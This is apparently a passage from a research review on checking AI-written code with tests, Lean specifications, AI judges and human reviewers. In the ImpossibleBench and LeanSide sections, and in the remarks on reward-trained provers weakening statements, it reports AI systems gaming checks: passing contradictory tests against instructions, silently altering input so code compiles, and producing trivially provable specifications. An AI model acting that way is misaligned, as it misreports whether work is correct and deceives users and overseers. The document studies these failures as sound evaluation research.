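The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The team examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

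A stricter test suite can easily go too far. In each of the 53 problems, the new tests had required something specific to the human fix. Even the new test in the Django example is debatable. In Yu and colleagues' summary, the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so an engineer on OpenAI's audit might have objected that the test checks something nobody asked for. The 20% figure therefore depends partly on accepting the human fix as the authority on what the issue meant.

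METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had already merged. Many of the objections were about code quality, which the tests were not meant to cover. The AI systems also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

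METR found much less of the problem that OpenAI had reported. Its maintainers also looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. Both results can be right, because OpenAI counted tests that would reject some correct solution, whereas METR counted the correct solutions that tests had rejected in a small sample of AI submissions.

### Six bugs as Lean specifications

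A formal specification can distinguish faulty code from fixed code when a project's tests don't. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues chose six SWE-bench bugs where the faulty code passed the repository's tests. For each, they wrote a Lean specification that the fixed code satisfies and the faulty code violates.

One bug was in SymPy's function for generating derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave nothing in its original place. The list 1, 0 has only one derangement, 0, 1. The faulty code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. This made no difference if the list was already sorted. For the list 1, 0, however, the code compared the candidate 1, 0 with 0, 1, found a difference in both places and accepted it, although nothing had moved. With the names changed slightly, the specification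 is:

```lean
def OnlyDerangements (accepts : List Nat → List Nat → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ original candidate : List Nat,
    accepts original candidate = true →
      ∀ pair ∈ original.zip candidate, pair.1 ≠ pair.2
```

`zip` pairs the items in matching positions, and the last line requires the two items in each pair to differ. The faulty code fails this for 1, 0.

The specification is weak in other ways. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that a filter that rejects every candidate would satisfy it, and say they deliberately allowed this because each specification targets a single bug. It also allows a filter to accept 5, 7 as a derangement of 1, 0, because it doesn't require the candidate to contain the same numbers as the original. That is harmless only if the surrounding code never passes the filter such a candidate.

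The six cases are limited evidence that specifications find more bugs than tests, because the researchers already knew what was wrong and chose the cases from about twenty attempts. Anyone who knew about the derangement bug could have caught it with a single test of the list 1, 0. The better argument for the specification is that "nothing stays in place" is the definition of a derangement, so someone could have written that condition before the bug existed, without thinking of an unsorted list.

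### When the tests contradict the description

An AI system that can see the tests has two specifications, the written description and the tests, and they may conflict. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such conflicts on purpose. One task is to count the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. From 10 to 20, with k = 3, the correct answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test expects 3. A second version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it.

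The AI systems were told to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to change the tests. A system could therefore pass only by violating those instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench in which a single expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of similar tasks based on short programming problems.

How often the models passed contradictory tests depended heavily on their instructions. GPT-5 passed them on 92% of the short problems under looser wording and 1% under the strictest, while o3, another OpenAI model, still passed them on 33% under the strictest. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting the models hand a problem to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero but also lowered scores on ordinary tasks.

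Zhong and colleagues call every pass cheating, which is fair under the strict instructions. The label is less clearly fair under the loosest instructions, which were both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. In a real project the description may be out of date and the test correct, and a programmer who noticed the conflict would ask about it. The models tested date from 2025, so their pass rates are weak evidence about current models, but the experiment's design would work for any system.

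### Tests that copy the program's mistakes

AI systems also write tests, often for code that already exists. Suppose a model writes a test for the year 1900 after reading a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year. If it relies on the code, it will give "true" as the expected result. If it gives the correct answer, "false", the test will fail, and many test-writing tools repair or discard failing tests as mistakes. Any test that survives this process expects "true". It will pass until someone corrects the function, and then its failure will make the correction look like a new bug.

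*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) studied code from 24 Java projects and found that the expected results that models generated mainly captured what the code did, not what it should do. The models did better when tests had meaningful names, which give some hint of what the programmer intended.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing faulty code reduces a model's ability to write tests that catch the faults. They collected faulty programs that five language models had written for standard exercises, then had the same models write tests. Tests written from the task description alone, in a fresh conversation, caught about 25% of the faults. Tests written in the conversation that had produced the faulty program caught about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by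 step did not remove the difference, and neither the number of tests nor the share of the code the tests ran explained it. When a model could see the code, also giving it the description improved detection by only about two percentage points.

The best recent measurement on real projects is by Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They took 145 past changes to three large Python libraries and inserted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one. Running each test on both versions gave four possible results:

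| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code, so it enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code, so it reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling a function in the normal way caused an error, and the generated test required that error.

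The study's design favours tests that enforce faults, because the model revised each test until it passed on the faulty code or the model ran out of attempts. An ordinary tool would have done the same, and would also have discarded the few tests that revealed a fault. The faults were artificial, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a stronger model might detect more of them. At the end of the period studied, 83–91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault. The researchers put the fault back into each later version of the code, which makes this figure less alarming than it sounds. Nearly all the other tests stopped enforcing their fault because developers had rewritten the relevant code.

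The obvious remedy is to hide the program from the model while it decides on the expected result. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) keeps only the inputs from each generated test and has the model supply the expected results from the written description. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried something similar with ten real bugs, and the models' expected results agreed more with the requirement than with the program. But those requirements came from people who had studied the fix. In practice, a written requirement may not exist, or may contain the same mistake as the program.

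### What a proof adds to the tests

A proof removes the risk of checking too few inputs. The every-fourth-year program is wrong for three years in every 400. If someone tests it on 100 random years and knows the right answer for each, it still has a 47% chance of passing, which is (1 − 3/400)¹⁰⁰. In an example from Amrollahi and colleagues, a fault that affects one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of going undetected in 1,000 random tests. Good testers don't choose at random, and one who knows the calendar would try 1900 early, but a proof doesn't require anyone to guess which inputs are likely to cause trouble.

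But a proof does nothing about where the expected answer came from. Someone who thinks that every fourth year is a leap year might write this specification:

```lean
def EveryFourth (isLeap : Nat → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ y : Nat, isLeap y = true ↔ y % 4 = 0
```

An AI system could easily write a program and prove that it satisfies `EveryFourth`, but the program would be wrong for 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300. A single test of 1900 would expose the mistake if the expected answer came from the calendar rather than from the person who wrote the specification.

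Amrollahi and colleagues argue that a specification is at least easier to review than a test suite, because it is one statement whose literal meaning nobody can dispute, while readers have to infer the general rule from a test suite. That is a good argument for the derangement function, but for leap years, far more people could confirm that 1900 should give false than could read the line of Lean.

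Their own experiment suggests that the specification can be the weaker part. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for 189 exercises from VERINA, and 142 passed the tests. The model then proved 29 of these correct and none wrong, and left the other 113 undecided. A stronger prover might find faults among those, but so far no proof had overturned a passing test result, whereas Feng had already found specifications in VERINA that were too weak.

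## When an AI system drafts the specification

Most people who want a program can't write Lean, so the easiest arrangement is for an AI system to write the specification as well. The work then goes through these stages:

1. A person describes what they want in plain language.
2. The AI system turns the description into a formal specification.
3. It writes a program.
4. It writes a proof that the program satisfies the specification, and the kernel checks the proof.
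5. It reports that it has verified the program.

If the AI system misreads the description in stage 2, it will probably write the program from the same misreading, and the proof will succeed. For example, if a person asks it to "remove duplicates", it might write both the specification and the program to keep one copy of each number, when the person wanted every repeated number removed entirely. If somebody else had written the program, they might have read the request correctly, and the proof would have failed, showing people that the request had two readings.

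### A transfer from someone else's account

In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), IBM researcher Farchi describes building a small online-banking simulation with ChatGPT. Farchi wrote the requirements in English with some mathematical notation, had ChatGPT generate 106 lines of Python from them, and deliberately didn't read the code line by line. Farchi meant to rely instead on reviewing the requirements and on a proof that transfers never change the total amount of money in the bank.

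ChatGPT later rewrote the requirements as contracts in Z, an older specification language. The English version required the user who sends the money to own the account it comes from. The Z version named the user but left out that requirement. A simplified Lean version of the mistake looks like this:

```lean
structure Transfer where
  user : Nat
  source : Nat
  target : Nat
  amount : Nat

def Allowed (balance : Nat → Nat) (t : Transfer) : Prop :=
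  t.amount ≤ balance t.source
```

This allows a transfer whenever the source account has enough money, whoever `user` is. The proof about the total didn't expose the problem, because stealing money doesn't change the total either. Farchi noticed the omission while reviewing the contracts. A simple program could have detected it, since `Allowed` never uses `user`. Goldweber and colleagues' simplest tool already checks for postconditions that ignore an input.

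Farchi's repair covers immediate transfers only. The published contract for scheduling a later transfer still doesn't require ownership, and the paper doesn't include the contract for carrying out scheduled transfers. Unless that second contract checks ownership, anyone can schedule a payment from another person's account.

The proof also has a gap. It treats the source and target as different accounts, but the requirements don't rule out a transfer from an account to itself. If an account holds 100 and someone transfers 30 from it to itself, the proof's rule for the source gives a new balance of 70 and its rule for the target gives 130. ChatGPT wrote the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and Farchi judged it correct after reading it. Writing the proof in Lean would have required someone to deal with the missing case.

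Farchi acknowledges that the same person wrote the requirements and judged the results, that the exact version of ChatGPT is unknown, and that nothing establishes that the Python code follows the contracts. One case can't show how often such omissions happen, but it does show that a bank can have a true and useful theorem about its money and still let customers steal from each other.

### Sixteen bug fixes

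In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a working toolkit for building AI agents. Claude used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for describing how systems with many simultaneous activities behave. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes, and some of the bugs depended on the order of events.

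Tolmach and Klaus, who write for the verification company Runtime Verification, say that translating existing code into Lean with an AI system is an excellent way to find bugs, but they don't think it shows whether the code is correct. The Lean version is an interpretation, so it might leave out what happens after an error, and a proof about it would still succeed. They prefer a translator that follows fixed rules, because correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it.

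Their company sells this kind of expertise, so it benefits if people conclude that AI-written proofs aren't enough, but the argument still holds. If Claude finds a bug in its Lean version and someone confirms it in the real code, it doesn't matter how accurate the rest of the Lean version was. But a proof by Claude that the Lean version has no more bugs applies to the real code only if the two behave alike.

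### Why weak specifications get through

A wrong specification is more likely to survive if it is easy to satisfy. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus, the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a highest value somewhere in the set. Here are three translations, all of which Lean accepts as well-formed:

| Translation | Can anyone prove it? |
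|---|---|
| If the set isn't empty, there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y | yes, with some work |
| The same, without requiring the set to be nonempty | no, because an empty set has no points |
| If the set isn't empty, then for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as high | yes, immediately, by choosing x = y |

The second and third translations are both wrong, and the third is the easiest to prove. Suppose an AI system writes 90 faithful statements and 10 trivial ones, and can prove a fifth of the faithful statements and all of the trivial ones. It then has 18 faithful theorems and 10 trivial ones, so the trivial share rises from 10% of the statements to 36% of the theorems without any intention to cheat.

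Training can make this worse. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent that earns a reward for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, looked for a related habit by giving AI translators steps of mathematical reasoning with deliberate mistakes. One step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. A specialized translator called Kimina produced this statement:

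```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51
```

Kimina had made x a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9 and so on, none of which is 5, so the theorem is vacuously true and can be proved. When the step had the correct answer, Kimina made x a real number, as it should have.

Cornish and colleagues tested AI models on 12,784 correct steps and an altered version of each. All four specialized translators often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best at translating correct steps, did this most often on the three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training on correct, provable mathematics makes the specialized translators do this. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a translator differently, and the general-purpose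 models are also far larger, which could explain the difference.

Feedback from the compiler can have a similar effect. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, that kept the Lean version from compiling. The system corrected the slip so the code would compile, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

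The same pattern shows up in specifications for programs. Using a method from *Path2Spec* (2026), GPT-5 wrote specifications for Java programs. Verification passed for 89.6% of them, but only 65.9% were complete when the researchers compared them with reference specifications.

### How well models write specifications

Early results were modest. Lahiri describes work published in 2024 in which language models wrote postconditions from plain-language descriptions of code in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught about one bug in eight, including some that an older tool had missed. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of its exercises, but a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong for only 52.3%.

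Scores have risen a good deal since then. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) improved on VERINA with a system that traces each failed check to a particular requirement and rewrites that part of the specification. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) used Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and problems from programming competitions. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate theorems from university textbooks. The CLEVER figures in the table come from Sosso and colleagues, and those for SysMoBench, a test that uses the code of real systems, come from Tolmach and Klaus.

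| Task | Score | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 Lean exercises | 86.6% (Claude Opus 4.5 with the repair system) | neither too weak nor too strong |
| CLEVER, 161 Lean exercises | 97.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | a reasonable reading of the description |
| CLEVER, same run | 34.8% | a proof of equivalence to a hidden reference |
| 581 competition problems in Verus | 77.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | the right verdict on every test case |
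| 227 textbook statements in Lean | 83% (GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each) | compiles, and GPT-5.2 judges it faithful |
| SysMoBench, real systems in TLA+ | about 46% (across leading models) | agrees with how the real code behaves |

The two CLEVER scores are far apart mainly because half of the hidden references are wrong. The higher score is the better guide, though it relies on the AI agents' own verdicts, which Sosso and colleagues inspected. That success doesn't carry over to harder work, since the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on only 51.1% of the competition problems. Those problems average more than 200 test cases each, including inputs that competitors designed to break one another's programs. The models were also limited to $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, and some of their specifications didn't compile.

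Easy tests inflate scores for specifications more than scores for code. When *VeriScale* (2026) made VERINA's tests harder, one model's code score fell by about 11% of its previous value, and its specification score fell by 24%. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar difference between code and specifications. They asked GPT-5.3-Codex to write ordinary Python programs for 187 problems it had specified incorrectly. It solved 153, so it usually understood the problem well enough to write a program.

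*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives the model a specification and has it write the program and proof, so the results don't show how well models write specifications. In Dafny, at least one of nine models succeeded on 87.3% of 157 tasks based on VERINA. Adding a plain-language description left this almost unchanged, at 86.6%. The models seem to have worked mostly from the formal specification. If so, the description would offer little protection against errors in it.

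On SysMoBench, nearly all the specifications had valid syntax, but less than half of their behaviour matched that of the real systems. Asked to specify Etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep copies on several machines consistent, Claude returned more or less the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. A specification of another system, ZooKeeper, kept both votes on record when a machine changed its vote from A to B, whereas the real code overwrites the first.

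Translation of textbook mathematics has improved fastest. GPT-5.2 produced acceptable translations of 21% of the statements in a single attempt. An agent that combined GPT-5.2 with search and feedback from Lean got 87.2% to compile, but only 57.7% passed as faithful. The two newest models reached 83% with a single attempt each.

### Comparing independent drafts

One remedy is to have two AI systems draft the specification separately and then try to prove that both drafts allow the same outputs for every input. If one draft of "remove duplicates" keeps one copy of each number and the other removes every number that appears more than once, the list 2, 2 becomes a single 2 under the first draft and an empty list under the second. The person can then say which answer is right.

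As with multiple kernels, comparing drafts catches a mistake only if the drafts don't all share it, and the wording of a request can lead every system to the same misreading. According to Lahiri, a typical model keeps one copy of each number, so ten drafts might agree and still be wrong for a person who wanted every number that appears more than once removed entirely.

Asking one model for several readings has limited benefit. Sosso and colleagues had Claude list every admissible reading of the exercises where its previous draft had not matched the reference. The reference was sound for 24 of these exercises, and one of Claude's new readings matched it in only nine of them.

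Proofs that two drafts are equivalent can also be hard to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an equivalence checker on 183 pairs of translations that their AI judges had accepted. It proved 113 pairs equivalent and left the other 70 undecided, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that two drafts differ. Two drafts also agree trivially if no program can satisfy either one, so Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a working program for each draft.

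### Translating the specification back

People who can't read Lean can have an AI system explain the specification in plain language, as *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* proposes, and compare the explanation with what they asked for. This is safer if the system writing the explanation hasn't seen the request, since it might otherwise just repeat it.

An explanation of a specification has to be literal to be useful. GPT-4's specification for finding the numbers that two lists share allowed an empty answer. An attentive reader could notice this from the explanation "Every number in the result is in both lists", but not from "The result contains the numbers the lists share", which silently corrects the error. AI systems are prone to making such corrections. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models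 could spot definitions that the researchers had made wrong, for instance by removing part of them. In some cases the models with the most background knowledge supplied the missing part and accepted the definition.

In LeanSide, the translation back into English was also wrong for 4 of the 40 unfaithful steps. A careful reader could in principle have caught the other 36. That is encouraging for changes of meaning, but omissions are harder to catch. Translated literally, the faulty bank contract would read "a transfer can go ahead if the source account has enough money". That sounds reasonable, so the reader would have to notice without prompting that it leaves out ownership.

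### AI judges

Another AI system can read the request and the specification and decide whether they match. This check uses few enough resources to run every time. Zhang and colleagues tested it by accepting a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 sampled translations. The reviewers considered 44 of the 46 accepted translations faithful.

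Agarwal and colleagues got a less encouraging result when GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 wrong ones, or 26%. The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a judge approves every correct specification and 26% of the wrong ones. If 10% of the specifications it receives are wrong, about 3% of those it approves will be wrong. If half are wrong, 21% of those it approves will be. The judge's approval is therefore much less reassuring on hard tasks, where wrong specifications are more common and people most need the check.

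Adding a second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, but the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini also approved 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 approved, so it filtered out very little. In the study of software terms, every model missed the same 69 faulty definitions. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the mistakes of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Those judges were checking finished work against a list of criteria, which may be easier than noticing that a criterion is missing.

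Judges also need context. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a statement gets its meaning from the surrounding text and from unwritten conventions. A judge that sees one sentence of a textbook can't know how the author defined its terms three chapters earlier. In Meta's textbook project, AI judges let through many statements that Lean users later rejected.

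A judge can also become less reliable as the systems it grades improve. GPT-5.2 and the other judge were fairly reliable on older translators. But a later review of 54 rejected translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 found only 4 with real translation errors. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 did part of that review, so it was reviewing some of its own work, although the review method had agreed well with people on an earlier set of rejections.

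### Known examples and expected consequences

A specification can be tested before anyone writes a program for it. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a search through a sorted list. The task is to return the first position of a given number, counting from zero, or −1 if the number isn't there. Each of these four faulty drafts fails a different kind of example:

| Mistake in the draft | Example that exposes it |
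|---|---|
| Every number must be larger than the one before | it rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| The list doesn't have to be sorted | it accepts the invalid list 3, 2, 3 |
| The answer can't be −1 | it rejects the correct answer for 24, which isn't in the first list |
| Any position that holds the number will do | it accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

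Testing a specification on wrong answers matters as much as testing it on right ones. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should have on 76.6% of the competition problems, but the success rate fell to 57.8% when Agarwal and colleagues also tried inputs and answers that the specifications should have rejected.

If an AI system writes the examples, it may get the expected answers wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that test suites written by language models accepted only 19–42% of correct programs, partly because the models invented requirements. These models had one attempt and no time to reason, so current systems in normal use should do better. The models were good at choosing inputs that expose faulty programs but bad at working out the expected answers. When the researchers replaced those answers with a trusted program's,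 the tests still caught 94% of wrong programs.

One can also check a specification by trying to prove properties that should follow from it. In the bank example, nobody's balance should go down unless they made a transfer themselves. An attempt to prove this from the faulty contract would fail at once and point to the missing condition. Another expected property, that the total stays constant, held despite the fault. The method therefore depends on which properties are listed, and someone who forgot about ownership when drafting the contract may well forget it again when listing them.

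Writing a verified program can fail to reveal flaws in its specification. In CLEVER, trying to write one exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. For most of the others, the AI agents wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification.

### A slow program as the specification

In the shortcut that de Moura recommends in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, the user and the AI system write the simple, slow program together. The AI system then writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same result. For the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, the simple program could be:

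```lean
def slowDifference (xs : List Int) : Int :=
  (xs.flatMap fun x => xs.map fun y => x - y).foldl max 0

def SameAsSlow (fast : List Int → Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs : List Int, fast xs = slowDifference xs
```

The slow program subtracts every number from every number and keeps the largest result. For the list 2, 9, 4, that takes nine subtractions and gives 7. A fast program would find the largest and smallest numbers in one pass and subtract once. For a thousand numbers, this replaces a million subtractions with about two thousand comparisons.

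Experts had approved a specification of this task that also allowed the answer 1,000 for the list 2, 9, 4. `SameAsSlow` can't be too weak in that way, because it permits exactly one answer for each list. People can also run the slow program on lists they understand, which they can't always do with a logical condition.

The drawback of using a slow program as the specification is that it has to return something in every case, including those nobody has thought about. The slow program here returns 0 for an empty list, so `SameAsSlow` rejects a fast program that returns −1 there to signal that no difference exists. If the AI system writes the slow program alone, it can build the same misreading of the task into both programs.

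When the trusted program already exists and the AI system has written a formal model of it, Tolmach and Klaus suggest an easier check, which is to run both on the same automatically generated inputs and compare the results. This proves nothing about untested inputs, and a model that matches the old program perfectly will also have that program's bugs.

### Asking the user where drafts disagree

Only the user knows what they meant, so a system called TiCoder is designed to find out from them with as few questions as possible. It has a language model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they give different results. It then shows the user one such input with a proposed output, and the user replies "yes", "no" or "undefined".

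Lahiri, who helped develop TiCoder, gives the example of a request to "find the shared elements from two lists". TiCoder first proposes that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], and the user agrees. It then proposes that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user says no, so TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps repeated numbers. The user has specified how to handle repeated numbers without reading any code or logic, and the example they approved remains as a test for later versions.

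In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and they found the work less mentally demanding with the tool. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, and Lahiri acknowledges that generating enough different candidates becomes computationally demanding for larger programs. Still, the method divides the work well, because the AI system finds an informative input, which models do well, and the person supplies the answer, which no model can determine for certain.

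TiCoder's questions come only from disagreements among the candidate programs. If every candidate lets any user move money out of any account, they will all give the same result, and TiCoder will not ask the bank whether it wanted that.

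## Who reviews specifications and how well people read them

If every draft of a bank's specification leaves out the check on who owns the account, somebody has to read it and notice. Most experiments on how well people notice such errors use temporal logic, a language for requirements about time. Its main words are "always", "eventually" and "until", and engineers use it to specify what robots and other machines may do.

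### A robot playing capture the flag

In *STL* (short for signal temporal logic), Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a robot that plays capture the flag on a grid. The robot has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding its opponents. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, then decided whether the robot would win on every route that satisfies the specification, would lose on some of those routes, or had no route that satisfies it. Each person judged 30 specifications and earned 67 cents per correct answer.

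Suppose a specification for a game requires the robot to reach the flag within 10 steps and return home within 20, but doesn't mention opponents. A route that passes right next to an opponent would satisfy the specification but lose the game. A reader who pictures a sensible route will probably not notice that the specification allows this one.

Participants scored 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward answering "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference, although many people preferred it. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well tended to score somewhat higher, but were just as confident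 when wrong as when right.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, tried to raise the scores by having two groups of participants draw routes before answering. They had to draw three winning routes that satisfied a specification before calling it valid, or a losing one before calling it invalid. There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would have scored 50%. The two groups scored 66% and 67%, compared with 62% for people who just answered. The difference wasn't significant, and the groups that drew routes took about twice as long.

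Many people who wrongly approved a specification had drawn routes that did satisfy it, so they understood the formula but missed the loophole. Finding three winning routes doesn't rule out a losing one that also satisfies the specification. One participant had a better method and imagined a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught.

### A missing "always"

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a robotics talk whose introduction to temporal logic contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it. The team then asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

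| Group | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing them |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met temporal logic before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

One formula says that if a light is red, it will be red three steps later. Without "always" in front, this applies only to the first moment, so a light that starts out green may do anything afterwards. In four answers, the researchers read the formula as if it began with "always", much as experts read "implies" as "if and only if" when they approved a specification that needed the latter.

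Several people have tried to teach the skill. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor whose users had answered 2,261 questions by April 2025, 23% of them incorrectly. Their most common mistake was assuming an "always" that wasn't there. The tutor picks questions that target each person's mistakes, so the error rate can't be used to tell whether anyone improved. *Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game that teaches the basics, but its designers haven't yet studied how much players learn from it.

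### Python postconditions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to reviewing an AI system's specifications, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions with postconditions that OpenAI's models had written. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They felt about equally sure of their judgments in both cases, and experience made no measurable difference.

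One function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Its incorrect postcondition requires the result to keep repeats from the first list, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it rejects the correct answer, [1]. Only 10% of the people who saw this postcondition noticed the error, though that figure is rough because each postcondition got about 14 answers on average.

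The correct version had a much higher approval rate, 92%. But "correct" in this study means only that a postcondition never rejects a right answer. This one requires the result to be sorted, to have no repeats, and to contain only elements found in both lists. An empty list always meets these requirements, so the postcondition has the same gap as GPT-4's specification for the same task.

The 49% therefore measures how well people notice postconditions that are too strong, which a failed proof would often expose anyway. The evidence on those that are too weak is less direct. Participants rated how completely each correct postcondition described its function, and these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well the postcondition caught bugs.

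Plain-language explanations didn't help either, even when they matched the postcondition exactly. People who read an incomplete explanation were less accurate than those who read an exact one, and more confident than those who read none. This casts doubt on the idea that people who can't read a specification can rely on an AI system's summary of it. Newer models would write better summaries, but the exact explanations in this experiment were already as accurate as a summary can be.

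### Experts and short Lean statements

None of these participants were reading Lean, and some of their difficulties wouldn't arise there. Temporal logic leaves time implicit, so a missing "always" is easy to overlook. In Lean, a requirement about the first moment would mention time 0, and one about every moment would include "for every t". Readers of Lean can make other mistakes, such as forgetting that its natural numbers include zero.

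The capture-the-flag task was also harder than checking a famous theorem. Participants had to foresee everything a specification allowed, whereas someone checking the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem compares it with a sentence they already know. A real reviewer can also take days, try examples and ask colleagues. But these advantages shrink when the specification is for software, because someone deciding whether a bank's rules prevent theft has to foresee what the rules allow, much like the participants who judged the robot.

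People's tendency to accept what they read seems more likely to carry over, since it appeared with both robots and Python. Hurley and colleagues didn't find it, though, so it may depend on how the question is asked.

Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers independently judge the same Lean translations of textbook statements, and any two reviewers agreed on 76–91% of the cases. One disagreement was over a map that preserves multiplication and never sends two different elements to the same place. The Lean version stated only the second property, because the map's type in Mathlib already guarantees that it preserves multiplication. Two reviewers rejected the translation and one accepted it. Some of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as a faithful translation rather than what the Lean code meant.

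Experts do find errors in specifications. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), four optimization specialists, all experienced with Lean, compared AI translations of 20 research papers with the originals, with two specialists reading each paper. They found 21 discrepancies in code that Lean had accepted. Nobody knows how many they missed. Measuring this would require planting errors and counting how many the readers catch. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) plans a similar test, in which one specification contains a deliberately wrong clause to expose people who answer from memory, but the test had not been run when the paper appeared.

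Software can do only a little of this reading. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes a tool that looks for contradictory assumptions, counterexamples and similar problems. Under its strict rule, the tool flagged 47 statements, two of them wrongly. But it catches just 5–8% of unfaithful statements, and the ones it misses are true and consistent but about the wrong thing.

### Ways of organizing review

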